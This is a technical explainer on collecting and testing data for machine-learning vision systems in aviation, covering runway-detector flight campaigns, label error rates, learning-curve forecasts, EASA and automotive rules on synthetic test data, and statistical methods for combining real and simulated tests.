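The data requirement lists the conditions to look for, and solar tables and weather records show when and where to find them. For a low sun ahead of the aircraft, the runway has to point towards the sunrise or sunset. At 45° latitude, the sun sets due west at the equinoxes, about 34° north of west in June and 34° south of west in December, so different runways are useful in different seasons. At the equinoxes, the sun takes just under an hour to set from 10° above the horizon. A test aircraft that needs ten minutes per circuit could record five or six low-sun approaches in an evening.

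Engineers should record each condition at several airports, and each airport in several conditions. If every hazy image comes from the same coastal airport, for example, the detector may learn to associate haze with a shoreline.

The choice of aircraft also affects the data. A small test aircraft flies more slowly than an airliner, vibrates differently and may carry the camera closer to the ground. Mounting the camera on a few airliners in scheduled service avoids these differences and records conditions roughly as often as they occur in service, but the engineers can't choose the weather. Acubed can, because it flies its own test aircraft. It describes real data as "often best" but slow and expensive to collect and label, and its article doesn't include the number of airports, flights or images.

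### The camera and the log

The campaign should use the final camera if it exists. If it doesn't, engineers can fly a substitute, save the raw sensor data, and apply the final image processing later. The raw data is worth storing because Cidon and colleagues found that changing only the processing software can change a model's answers.

When the final camera arrives, engineers can mount it beside the substitute for some flights and take pictures with both simultaneously. Suppose they collect 2,000 pairs, and the detector succeeds on only the substitute's picture in 60 pairs and on only the final camera's picture in 20. The final camera raises the failure rate by 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.45 points if the pairs are independent. If the cameras had photographed different scenes, and the failure rates were 5% and 7%, the standard error would be about 0.75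 points.

Each file also needs a record of the conditions. For the runway camera, this would include:

- the time, the runway, and the aircraft's position and attitude
- the camera's serial number, lens, software version and exposure
- the visibility, the state of the runway surface and when someone last cleaned the lens.

Engineers can calculate the sun's position afterwards from the time and place, but they cannot reconstruct dirt on the lens. Without records of these conditions, they cannot reweight the test results when the airline's routes change. Recording a few items that are not in the data requirement, such as the lens type, takes little effort and may help engineers explain a failure later.

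### Labels with a stated error rate

Labelling data can take longer than flying to collect it. Outlining an object in a driving image takes 15 to 40 seconds, according to Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. At that rate, 100,000 images with ten cars each take about 4,200 to 11,100 hours (170 to 460 24-hour days), or several years of work for one person.

For runways, a program can do much of the labelling by using the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to project surveyed corner positions into the image. The camera's clock must agree closely with the clock used to record the position and attitude. If the nose is pitching at 3° a second and the camera's clock is a tenth of a second off, the projected corners will be almost five pixels from where they should be.

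To measure the label error rate, a second person can label a random sample without seeing the original labels, and an expert can settle the disagreements. If 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, the rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the detector is allowed to fail on at most 1% of images, label errors at that rate could make it unclear whether the detector meets the requirement.

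The labelling error rate should be stated separately for each distance band. With the image format from Bougacha and colleagues, one pixel covers nearly 7 m at a distance of 6,000 m and about 30 cm at 280 m. A labeller who is always one pixel off is therefore accurate near the runway, but at 6,000 m the error is a noticeable fraction of the runway's width.

### More airports or more frames?

An approach from 6,000 m to 280 m lasts about 80 seconds at 70 m/s, and a camera taking 12 frames a second records almost 1,000 frames in that time. Most of them look alike, so they give much less information than 1,000 separate approaches would.

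A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much less. Suppose a test set covers A airports, with k approaches at each and m frames from each approach. The variance of the measured failure rate is then

s₁²/A + s₂²/(A·k) + s₃²/(A·k·m)

where s₁ describes how much the failure rate varies between airports, s₂ how much it varies between approaches to the same airport, and s₃ how much results vary between frames of the same approach. The table uses invented values of 2, 6 and 16 percentage points, which would suit a detector that fails on about 3% of frames. Every plan has 200 approaches.

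| Airports | Approaches at each | Frames from each approach | Frames to label | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 5 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.64 |

Labelling ten times as many frames from the same five airports improves the estimate by only 1%. Visiting 40 airports and labelling a tenth as many frames gives a much better estimate, though the extra travel may cost more than the labelling saves. The BDD100K driving dataset has this kind of breadth. Lucas and colleagues say it came from 50,000 drives in varied places and weather.

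### Reserving whole airports and days

Splitting the data by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues did, can still put recordings from the same day in both the training and test sets. If an aircraft visits three airports in one afternoon, its recordings from all three will have the same smudge on the lens and probably similar haze. If two of the airports are in the training set and one is in the test set, the detector has already been trained on that afternoon's smudge and haze.

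Engineers can prevent this by reserving both airports and days before anyone trains on the recordings. Suppose a campaign covers 40 airports over 60 days, and they draw 8 airports and 12 days at random for testing. If the aircraft visits all airports equally often on all days, the approaches divide as follows:

| | Ordinary day | Reserved day |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary airport** | 64%, for training and tuning | 16%, tests new days |
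| **Reserved airport** | 16%, tests new airports | 4%, tests both |

Approaches on reserved days at ordinary airports show how the detector would perform on existing routes, and approaches at reserved airports show how it might perform when the airline adds a destination. Only 4% of approaches test both. To increase that share, engineers can fly to the reserved airports only on reserved days and to the others only on ordinary days. The strict test set then contains 20% of the approaches, leaving 80% for training, but engineers can no longer tell whether a failure came from the airport or the day.

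A random draw can also put every snowy or coastal airport in the training set. Drawing separately within groups of similar airports avoids this.

### Forecasting the number of training images

To estimate how many training images they need, engineers train the detector on growing subsets of the images they already have, measure its error on the validation set and fit a learning curve:

error = a·n^(−b) + c

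Here n is the number of training images, b describes how quickly the error falls, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the error is 8% with 1,000 images and 4% with 4,000. If c is zero, quadrupling the data halves the error, so b is 0.5. Reaching 1% takes two more halvings, which means 4,000 × 4 × 4 = 64,000 images.

Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, however, and other values of c fit them equally well.

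| Floor c | Exponent b | Predicted error at 16,000 images | Images needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.00% | 64,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.55 | 2.13% | about 138,000 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 2.29% | no number is enough |

Even after collecting 16,000 images, engineers would struggle to tell these curves apart. With 20,000 independent validation images, the standard error of a measured error rate of 2% is about 0.1 percentage points. If the measured error is 2.00%, that is small enough to make a floor of 1% look doubtful, but too large to distinguish a floor of 0% from one of 0.5%. With 2,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.3 points, and all three curves remain plausible.

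Results also vary by chance between training runs, so engineers should train several times at each training-set size. *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) treats choosing the number of repetitions as one of the main challenges in fitting learning curves.

If the error seems to level off above the target, more images of the same kind will not solve the problem. The labels may be wrong, the model may be too small for the task, or the camera may not record enough detail. Looking through the remaining failures takes less work than another campaign and may show which of these is the cause.

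### How reliable are the forecasts?

Lucas and colleagues tested four curve formulas on seven image tasks, including finding objects in street scenes. They found that a curve that predicts accuracy well can still be far off on how much data is needed. In one example, a model needed 900,000 images from the ImageNet collection to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to 600,000 images misjudged the accuracy by 1 to 6 points and the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000.

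Because learning curves flatten, a small mistake in the predicted error leads to a larger mistake in the estimated number of images. With b = 0.5 and no floor, the number of images needed varies with the inverse square of the error, so a forecast that is 10% off in error is about 20% off in images. The formula that best predicted ImageNet accuracy from a tenth of the data would have led a developer to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as necessary.

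In the main experiment, Lucas and colleagues simulated a developer who starts with 10% of a dataset (20% for PASCAL VOC), forecasts how much data is needed, collects that amount and repeats the process for up to five rounds. They also tried aiming slightly above the target, by a margin chosen in advance on a collection of small photographs. For forecasts made with the power law above, the table gives the amount of data collected divided by the amount needed. Each ratio is the lowest over a range of targets, so a value below 1 means the developer missed at least one target.

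| Dataset and task | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classifying photos | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| PASCAL VOC, finding objects | 1.08 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K, outlining street scenes | 0.49 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, mapping the road from above | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

Using several rounds helped more reliably than using the margin. With the margin but only one round, the developer in the nuScenes task would have collected at least 24 times as much data as needed. Lucas and colleagues recommend using the margin and planning for up to five rounds.

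Five rounds may be too many for an aircraft campaign, because each one needs a crew, permissions and suitable weather. The simulation also made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. Every round drew random images from the same dataset, the model stayed the same, and the researchers read the scores from a curve measured earlier instead of training again. In a runway campaign, the second round may take place in another season at other airports, and the scores will then follow a different curve.

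*A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) makes forecasts over a limited number of rounds, starting with only five images per class for classification and ten for object detection. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) fits curves to data from a medical imaging pilot to estimate whether the target is achievable, what the labels will cost and how much both estimates depend on the target. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that these curves are less well-behaved than researchers had thought. A formula whose predicted error always falls cannot forecast the error well if it sometimes rises as data are added.

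### Cost and deadline

A developer also has to weigh the cost of collecting too much against the cost of missing the target. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe a method called Learn-Optimize-Collect that does this. It fits many learning curves to resampled measurements, which gives a probability that each amount of data will be enough. With one round left, it chooses the total q that minimises

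cost per image × (q − images already collected) + penalty × probability that q is too few

Suppose a developer planning a runway campaign already has 4,000 images, and each new one costs €5. The last three columns give the expected total cost in millions of euros, each for a different penalty.

| Total images | Chance that they are enough | Collection cost | Penalty €0.5m | Penalty €1m | Penalty €2m |
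|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0 | **0.50** | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 64,000 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.58 | **0.68** | 0.88 |
| 140,000 | 95% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| 200,000 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the penalty for missing the target is €2 million, the developer should collect far more than the middle estimate of 64,000, but if it is €0.5 million, the cheapest choice is to collect nothing and accept the loss. The method treats a missed target only as a cost, so for a safety requirement the penalty should be the cost of delaying or cancelling the product, not the cost of selling a detector that fails the requirement.

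Mahmood and colleagues compared their method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, with simple power-law extrapolation on six datasets, using one, three or five rounds of data collection. Extrapolation missed the target more than 30% of the time in 15 of the 18 settings. Learn-Optimize-Collect missed it less than 10% of the time in 11 settings, according to the published table (the text says 12). On ImageNet with five rounds, Learn-Optimize-Collect reduced the failure rate from 56% to 2%, and collection cost only 10% more than the minimum. With one round, its failure rate was still 37%.

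This reliability is sometimes expensive. On BDD100K with one round, the method cut failures from 77% to 12% but cost about three times the minimum. The researchers also tried it with two kinds of data at different prices, such as labelled and unlabelled street scenes, which is closer to a developer's choice between real and rendered images. With one round and unlabelled images at a hundredth of the price of labelled ones, failures fell from 79% to 30%, but the cost rose to more than 14 times the minimum. These experiments used the same kind of simulation as Lucas and colleagues' work, so they don't show how well the method would work after a change of season or camera.

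### Conditions that random flights miss

Learning curves describe the average image, and rare conditions hardly affect the average. Suppose a low sun reflects off a wet runway on 0.5% of flights. The probability that 200 random flights all miss it is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Collecting 60 examples would take about 12,000 random flights on average, and about 14,700 to be 95% sure of getting them. Each example has to come from a separate flight, since 60 frames from one approach with glare would show the same puddles.

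With targeted collection, engineers go where they expect the condition. They could send the test aircraft to a west-facing runway on evenings when showers are due to clear. If the condition occurs on half of those evenings and each gives six approaches, collecting 60 examples takes about 20 evenings. Glare will then be overrepresented in the data. If 6% of the collected approaches have glare, compared with 0.5% in service, engineers should give each glare approach a weight of about one-twelfth when they estimate the overall failure rate. Reweighting can't correct for the lack of variety in the 60 examples, which all come from about ten evenings at a few airports, in weather that was forecast.

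Staging the scene gives more control. A fire engine could spray the runway before each approach, but the surrounding grass and taxiways would stay dry, and the detector could learn to rely on that contrast. Weighting does not help here either, because the staged images don't match the real condition. Staging makes most sense for events that are too dangerous to wait for, such as a vehicle on the runway. Even then, you need some natural examples to check that the detector hasn't just learned cues specific to the staging.

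A third option is to record many ordinary flights and use the current detector to choose which frames people should label. Usually it picks the ones on which its confidence is low, a form of active learning. An invented example shows the advantage and the risk:

| Unlabelled frames | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector unsure | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Detector confident | 95,000 | 0.5% | 475 |

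Labelling the 5,000 unsure frames finds 1,000 failures, while labelling 5,000 random frames would find about 74. But it misses the 475 confident failures, which are almost a third of all failures and may be the most dangerous. The US Air Force's target-recognition program was confident even when it was wrong, so this method would probably have missed most of its errors. The selected frames also can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, because they would give 20% instead of about 1.5%.

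Labelling a random sample as well fixes both problems with a modest trade-off. If engineers labelled 4,000 frames the model was unsure about and 1,000 random ones, they would still find about 800 failures among the unsure frames. The random frames would give an unbiased estimate and a few failures where the model was confident. Active learning doesn't make budgeting easier, though. Lucas and colleagues repeated their forecasts with it and found the same difficulties.

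### One instrumented fighter for a fleet

Some campaigns put sensors on a few vehicles to build a model for many. Strain gauges measure how much an aircraft's structure stretches in flight, which helps show how fast it is wearing out, but maintaining them on a whole fleet is difficult and expensive. All the aircraft already record data such as speed, altitude and the positions of the control surfaces. A model that predicts strain from those records would need training data from gauges on only a few aircraft.

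*Analyse des biais dans la prédiction des déformations mécaniques d’un avion* (Ferrassou, Escande et al., 2026) uses data from one Rafale fighter that the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, had fitted with gauges. The aircraft made about a hundred flights of several hours each. The researchers kept only the 43 flights with two 2,000-litre external tanks, to reduce variation between loads. They trained models on 30 flights, tuned them on 8 and tested them on 5, and repeated this with six different splits. They never divided a flight between sets.

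Three types of model did well on average, but on some flights all three were off by a steady amount at the same moments. These offsets affected about 20% of the test flight time and occurred even on flights very similar to the training flights. The models predicted the sharp peaks during manoeuvres accurately. When the researchers separated the signal into quick changes and a slow trend, the whole offset was in the trend. They suspect measurement errors, perhaps because temperature changes make the sensors drift, but have not yet tested this.

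If they are right, the offset is part of the floor c, and recording another hundred flights with the same sensors would not remove it. An average over all the test flights would have hidden the problem, which is a good reason to report results flight by flight.

The study used only one aircraft, so it couldn't test whether the model works on other Rafales. In the variance formula above, aircraft would take the place of airports, and with A = 1, more flights would not reduce the first term. The researchers also chose test flights within the range of the training flights, which suits a study of offsets but leaves out the flights most likely to cause trouble in service. To support a claim about a fleet, a campaign would need gauges on several aircraft. Engineers could then train on all but one, test on the one left out and repeat for each aircraft. They would also have to include the other external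 loads that the fleet carries.

### Ukraine's battlefield images

A military can also collect design data during operations. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled battlefield frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat system. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* adds that thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supplied the data. Few peacetime campaigns could match this variety, which would ease the shortage of viewing angles that Defense One described.

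Five million frames are far fewer than 5 million independent examples, because many come from the same flight. The frames were collected on tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, so each flight supplied roughly 50 to 500 on average. A test set drawn from them should consist of whole flights, and preferably whole areas of the front.

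Ukraine opened the data to allies in March 2026. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that companies train and test their models on the platform but cannot download the images. The ministry removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Britain, the first foreign partner, invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses in September. Denmark has since joined, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). Access is free, but companies must license the resulting software to Ukraine's army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which cites the New York Times.

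Ukraine has also collected more targeted data. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a separate platform that gives developers of interceptors visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones. More than 150 developers joined the platform and trained almost 400 models, and LB.ua reported in November 2026 that the platform would merge into Avengers Labs.

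The performance of the resulting models is hard to judge. The ministry says that a detector trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate, describe the test, or explain how it counted the targets. A well-hidden vehicle that neither the detector nor a person noticed would be missing from the total.

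Operational images are also biased towards the places where drones flew and the objects that people managed to label, so successful camouflage is probably underrepresented. Delaying the release of data protects soldiers, but a model may then train on last season's camouflage and vehicles. British forces may also use different cameras over different terrain, so a British developer would still need recordings from its own cameras to measure the remaining gap. Since the developer cannot download the images, it would depend on the platform for label error rates and counts of each condition.

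## Can synthetic tests replace real ones in qualification?

A collection campaign will never record every approach that the runway detector may have to handle. Some are too rare, and others, such as those with steep banks at low height, are too dangerous to fly just to collect images. Engineers can easily render these approaches, but whether tests on the rendered images should count towards qualification depends on what the engineers want to conclude from them.

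Engineers can use synthetic tests to find failures. They vary the sun, haze and bank angle in a simulator until the detector misses the runway, then check whether the failure is real, for instance by flying a milder version of the same approach. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this, because a false alarm wastes only some of an engineer's time.

The other use is to estimate how often the detector will fail in service, and here every inaccuracy in the simulator goes into the answer. Take the airline from the earlier illustration, where 30% of images have a low sun and the detector fails on 8% of those and on 0.5% of clear ones. Suppose the renderer leaves out lens flare, so that the detector fails on only 2% of the rendered low-sun images:

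0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.95%

The true rate is 2.75%, but the engineers couldn't detect the error from the simulated results alone, however many images they rendered. To rely on a failure rate from simulation, they therefore need separate evidence that simulated and real results agree in the conditions it covers.

### EASA's rule on test data

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers the origin of test data in DM-07-5, one of its suggested ways of meeting the objective on data verification. For safety-related applications, EASA asks developers to allocate the test set independently of the training and validation sets, with no data point in common. This independence requirement should be stricter for more critical applications. Ideally the test data are real, and developers add synthetic data "where appropriate". EASA's example is data at or beyond the limit of the flight envelope, the range of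 speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which an aircraft can fly safely.

The rule sets no maximum share of synthetic data and no standard for simulators. A developer would have to agree on both with EASA, which can apply the concept paper to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of how a particular issue will be settled.

EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models. A surrogate model, such as a network that imitates an airflow simulation, is a fast approximation of a slower, more detailed model. Its test set can consist entirely of the detailed model's output, since that is what the surrogate is supposed to reproduce. Somebody still has to show that the detailed model matches the physical world. The runway detector doesn't qualify, because it has to find runways in real photographs.

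Synthetic training and test sets that have no data point in common are only weakly independent. If engineers render 100,000 images and divide them by airport, the two sets share no image and no runway, but they still share the renderer's mistakes. Bougacha and colleagues had a detector that did well on X-Plane images and poorly on others, and it would have passed such a test. Another part of EASA's guidance (DM-07-3) comes closer to addressing this problem. The errors it lists for developers to identify include those from relying on a single source of data and those from using different cameras in design and operation, and a renderer can cause both.

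EASA is less strict about data in general than about test data. Under DM-01, developers may use synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors to fill gaps in completeness or representativeness.

EASA's announcement of the proposed third issue mentions no change to the rule on test data. But the new material on operations with no person present may make the rule harder to meet, because such systems will have to handle emergencies that a crew would otherwise take over, and many of those are hard to stage. The wording could still change, since EASA was still calling the third issue a proposal in its paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

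### Rules for cars and spacecraft

Car regulators have been more specific about what a simulator has to prove. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and it lets a manufacturer submit virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can simulate
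- accuracy, or how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness, or how sound the code and input data are
- usability, or how much training and experience the users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well the tools suit the ODD and the tests in question.

The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five properties. In both, the manufacturer compares simulated tests with physical ones and states the scope within which the comparison holds.

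The EU regulation has been binding since 2022. The UN guidelines are not binding, but the UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a binding global regulation for automated driving.

Unlike EASA's rule, which covers the dataset, the car rules cover the tool that produces it. A developer who followed the car rules for the runway detector would have to record who built the renderer, test how much the results change with its settings, and compare its images with photographs before using any of them as evidence. This is a good model for aviation, although the car rules also leave it to the manufacturer to propose how accurate the tool must be.

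Most other documents are voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including dataset management. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before its members agree on a full standard. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, also lists a draft standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440. For aircraft, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which ELISA listed in June 2026 as due by the end of the year.

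ECSS, the organisation that maintains common standards for European space projects, published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024. The handbook is supporting material, not a standard, and it excludes software of criticality category A, the highest. It explains that existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and not systems that learn, so for now each project has to define its own standards.

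The handbook's rule of thumb for classifiers is that an F1 score above 0.9 is very good and a model scoring below 0.8 should be discarded, although the acceptable level depends on the application. These thresholds are of little use unless the project also specifies where the test images come from. For example, a cloud detector could score 0.92 on synthetic images, which counts as very good, but 0.75 on pictures from orbit, which is low enough to discard it.

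### Checking the images

A rendered runway can look right to a pilot and still lack something that the detector relies on. Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* summarises a paper, written jointly with the British AI company Faculty, that argues developers must assure synthetic data before they can assure a model trained on it. It recommends statistical measurements and tests with a model instead of a visual check.

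In one comparison, the synthetic images had a lower spectral centroid (the average spatial frequency, weighted by strength) than the real ones, meaning they had less fine detail. This would matter for the runway detector, because a distant runway is only a few pixels wide. Thales adds that such a difference does not automatically make the data unusable. Engineers can use it to see where to improve the generator, and repeat the measurement after every change.

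The test with a model uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images internally. Engineers plot the embeddings of real and synthetic images together. If the images cluster by source as strongly as by content, the network has learned the shortcut of telling real images from synthetic ones.

Wei and colleagues found with their robot models that clustering is not always harmful in training, but it is more serious in a test. If the detector processes rendered runways differently from photographed ones, its success on rendered runways is poor evidence of how it will perform on photographed ones.

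Thales also recommends designing the checks around each generation method's known faults, such as over-sharpened edges, repeated tiles and unrealistic uniformity. Synthetic images that are too clean can make classes look easier to separate than they are, so a detector does well on them but fails on real images where the classes overlap. These checks are easy to run because they don't need matching pairs of real and synthetic images. However, they only compare images and don't test how the detector behaves, which is what qualification depends on.

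### Running the same cases in both worlds

Engineers can compare the detector's behaviour on real and synthetic images by recreating real recordings in the simulator. They take frames from test flights with the final camera, render each one with the same runway, aircraft position, attitude, sun and visibility, and run the detector on both versions. The first LARD collection would allow a small trial of this kind because some runways appear in both its real and synthetic images.

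The most detailed comparison is between outputs. For each pair, engineers measure how far the predicted corners are from the true ones in both the photograph and the render. A constant difference, such as an error that is always half a pixel smaller on renders, is easy to correct. Unrelated errors are a worse problem, because a photograph with a large error can have a render with a small one.

Next they compare failures. Suppose that the detector fails on 40 of 1,000 photographs, and that engineers try two simulators (all the numbers are invented):

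| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both photograph and render | 30 | 2 |
| Fails on photograph only | 10 | 38 |
| Fails on render only | 10 | 38 |
| Succeeds on both | 950 | 922 |
| Failure rate on renders | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Correlation between failures | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Both simulators match the real failure rate of 4.0% exactly, but simulator B's failures are almost unrelated to the real ones. Its matching rate is a coincidence that may disappear when the airline's routes change. A developer who compared only the failure rates would have accepted both simulators. Simulator A reproduces 30 of the 40 real failures, so it is also much better for finding faults.

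Engineers should then test several versions of the detector, because they often use a simulator to choose between them. A simulator that gets the failure rates wrong can still be useful if it ranks the versions correctly. But the ranking can also be wrong. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, a digital benchmark favoured the model that did worse on real photographs.

In all of these comparisons, engineers who adjust a renderer until it matches certain flights must validate it on other flights, just as they would a model. They also need to report agreement separately for each condition. In the airline illustration, the detector fails on the same share of rendered and photographed images in clear light, but that agreement does not reveal the missing flare.

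### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

Pairs can be used to validate the simulator, and they also let engineers use many simulated runs to estimate the real failure rate more precisely, with a statistical method called control variates. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to cars and a walking robot.

Engineers need n pairs, each with a real and a simulated result for the same case, and k extra cases that they run only in simulation. The estimate is

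real average on the pairs + β × (simulated average on the extra cases − simulated average on the pairs)

If the detector fails more often on the extra renders than on the renders in the pairs, the pairs were probably easier than usual, and the formula raises the estimate. The factor β controls how far. Its best value is

β = k/(k + n) × covariance of real and simulated results / variance of simulated results

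With simulator A and 19,000 extra renders, β is about 0.70. If the detector fails on 4.5% of the extra renders, the estimate becomes

4.0% + 0.70 × (4.5% − 4.0%) = 4.35%

This result holds even if the simulator is biased. If the simulator made every failure rate one point too high, the extra point would appear in both simulated averages and cancel. The simulated results must still rise and fall with the real ones.

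The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results:

variance of the estimate = (variance of a single real result / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

In the example, adding renders to the photographs lowers the standard error from 0.62 to 0.43 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction with photographs alone would take about 2,080, roughly twice as many. With simulator B, β is about 0.01 and the extra renders change almost nothing. A poor simulator therefore does little harm as long as engineers estimate β from the pairs.

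When k is very large, n pairs are equivalent to n/(1 − ρ²) real tests. The table shows this number for 100 pairs.

| Correlation | 100 extra simulated cases | 900 extra | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 236 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 182 | 533 | 1,026 |

When the correlation between simulated and real test results is 0.3, no amount of simulation is worth more than ten extra real tests. Improving the simulator to raise the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 is worth far more than running it longer.

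The correlation is estimated from the pairs, so it is uncertain. If 100 pairs give a correlation of 0.8, the true value could be from about 0.72 to 0.86, assuming roughly normal results. The 278 could then be as low as 205 or as high as 387, so a cautious developer would claim 205.

Prediction-powered inference, which Luo and colleagues cite as a related method, applies the same correction to labels. Suppose the airline has 100,000 unlabelled photographs from its flights. A model too large to run on the aircraft marks the runway corners in all of them, and people mark the corners in 1,000 of them. Engineers measure the detector's failure rate against the large model's labels on the full set. They then correct that rate by the difference between the failure rates measured with the two kinds of label on the 1,000. For a camera, this has a clear advantage over rendering because the images are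 real and only the labels are artificial, but it requires a camera that is already flying.

The simplest form of prediction-powered inference fixes β at 1, which is risky when the predictions are poor. With simulator B's results as the predictions, β = 1 would roughly double the variance compared with using the photographs alone. Later versions choose β from the data.

### When the calculation goes wrong

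The formula assumes that engineers drew both the pairs and the extra cases at random from service conditions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is often not true, because companies tend to collect "interesting" or safety-critical cases.

Suppose the test aircraft flew only in clear weather, so every pair has clear light, where the detector fails on 0.5% of photographs and 0.5% of renders. The extra renders follow the airline's routes, with 30% low sun, and still lack flare, so the detector fails on 0.95% of them. With β at 0.70, the estimate is

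0.5% + 0.70 × (0.95% − 0.5%) ≈ 0.8%

The true rate is 2.75%. The correlation looked good because it was good in clear light, and the calculated margin of error does not reflect the mistake.

Choosing the wrong extra cases can instead raise the estimate. If engineers reused renders from a search for failures, in which the detector failed 20% of the time, the estimate in the simulator A example would rise from about 4% to 15%.

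Engineers can avoid both mistakes by doing the calculation separately for each condition and weighting the results by the operational profile. This requires pairs from every condition, including low sun. Pairs from the same approach provide less evidence than an equal number from separate approaches, as with any frames filmed seconds apart.

Very low failure rates are harder to estimate. If the detector fails once in 100,000 images, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 pairs contain no real failure. Engineers then have no real failures to correlate with the simulated results, so the formula cannot use simulated successes as evidence. They could instead pair a continuous quantity that varies from image to image, such as the error in the corner positions. But the method estimates the average error, which can be small even if rare errors are enormous. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation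 and leave the worst cases to future work.

### Do synthetic tests predict real results?

Luo and colleagues tried the method in three settings, and the correlations ranged from almost perfect to almost nothing.

The best results came from cars. The researchers used an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs scenes from real driving logs and can render new camera views if the simulated car leaves the recorded path. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated runs plus 781 extra simulated runs. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real runs, close to the 919 it would have matched if every simulated run had been as good as a real one. Across four estimates, covering two measures at intersections and on curving roads, adding simulation reduced the variance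 by about 70–83%.

These figures probably overstate how well synthetic tests match real ones. The simulator started from recordings of the same scenes, so it already had the other vehicles' positions, which largely determine the distance to them. A runway rendered from a map and a weather report starts from less information. The closest distance is also a smooth quantity that exists in every scene, unlike a failure.

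A test on a four-legged robot gave the opposite result. The researchers sent it 200 velocity commands, let it walk for two seconds on each, and compared its average speed error with the error in simulation. They ran another 400 commands in simulation only. The correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, so adding the simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimated real error by only 0.3%. Engineers had trained the controller in simulation and it worked on the real robot, but its simulated error on a given command was almost useless for predicting the real one.

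Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate. Overall, the variance fell by about 6%. They equate this with 38% more real tests, which seems far too high. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to about 6% more tests. The 38% figure appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for training.

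The remaining experiment compared two simulations from the nuPlan driving dataset, one in which other road users follow fixed paths and a more compute-intensive one in which they react. Near long vehicles, the average error in the planned path correlated at 0.79 between the two, enough for 350 pairs to replace 715 reactive runs. At intersections, the share of cases that came within a second of a collision correlated at only about 0.43, so 100 pairs would be worth at most 123 reactive runs. The near-collision measure benefited less, although it is much closer to what a safety case needs.

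So a simulator's results can correlate closely with real ones on one measure and only moderately on another, and its performance on one product doesn't reliably predict its performance on the next. The runway detector's developers would have to measure the correlation for missed runways on their own camera.

### How much credit should simulation get?

The case for accepting more virtual tests is strongest for conditions that real flights can't safely or reliably capture. A pilot cannot safely photograph a runway from a 30° bank at the end of an approach, and a low sun over a wet runway may not appear in 200 flights. A simulator can also reproduce how the detector's errors affect the images it receives next, which a fixed set of photographs cannot do. Engineers can repeat every simulated test after each software update, while repeating the flights would be too expensive.

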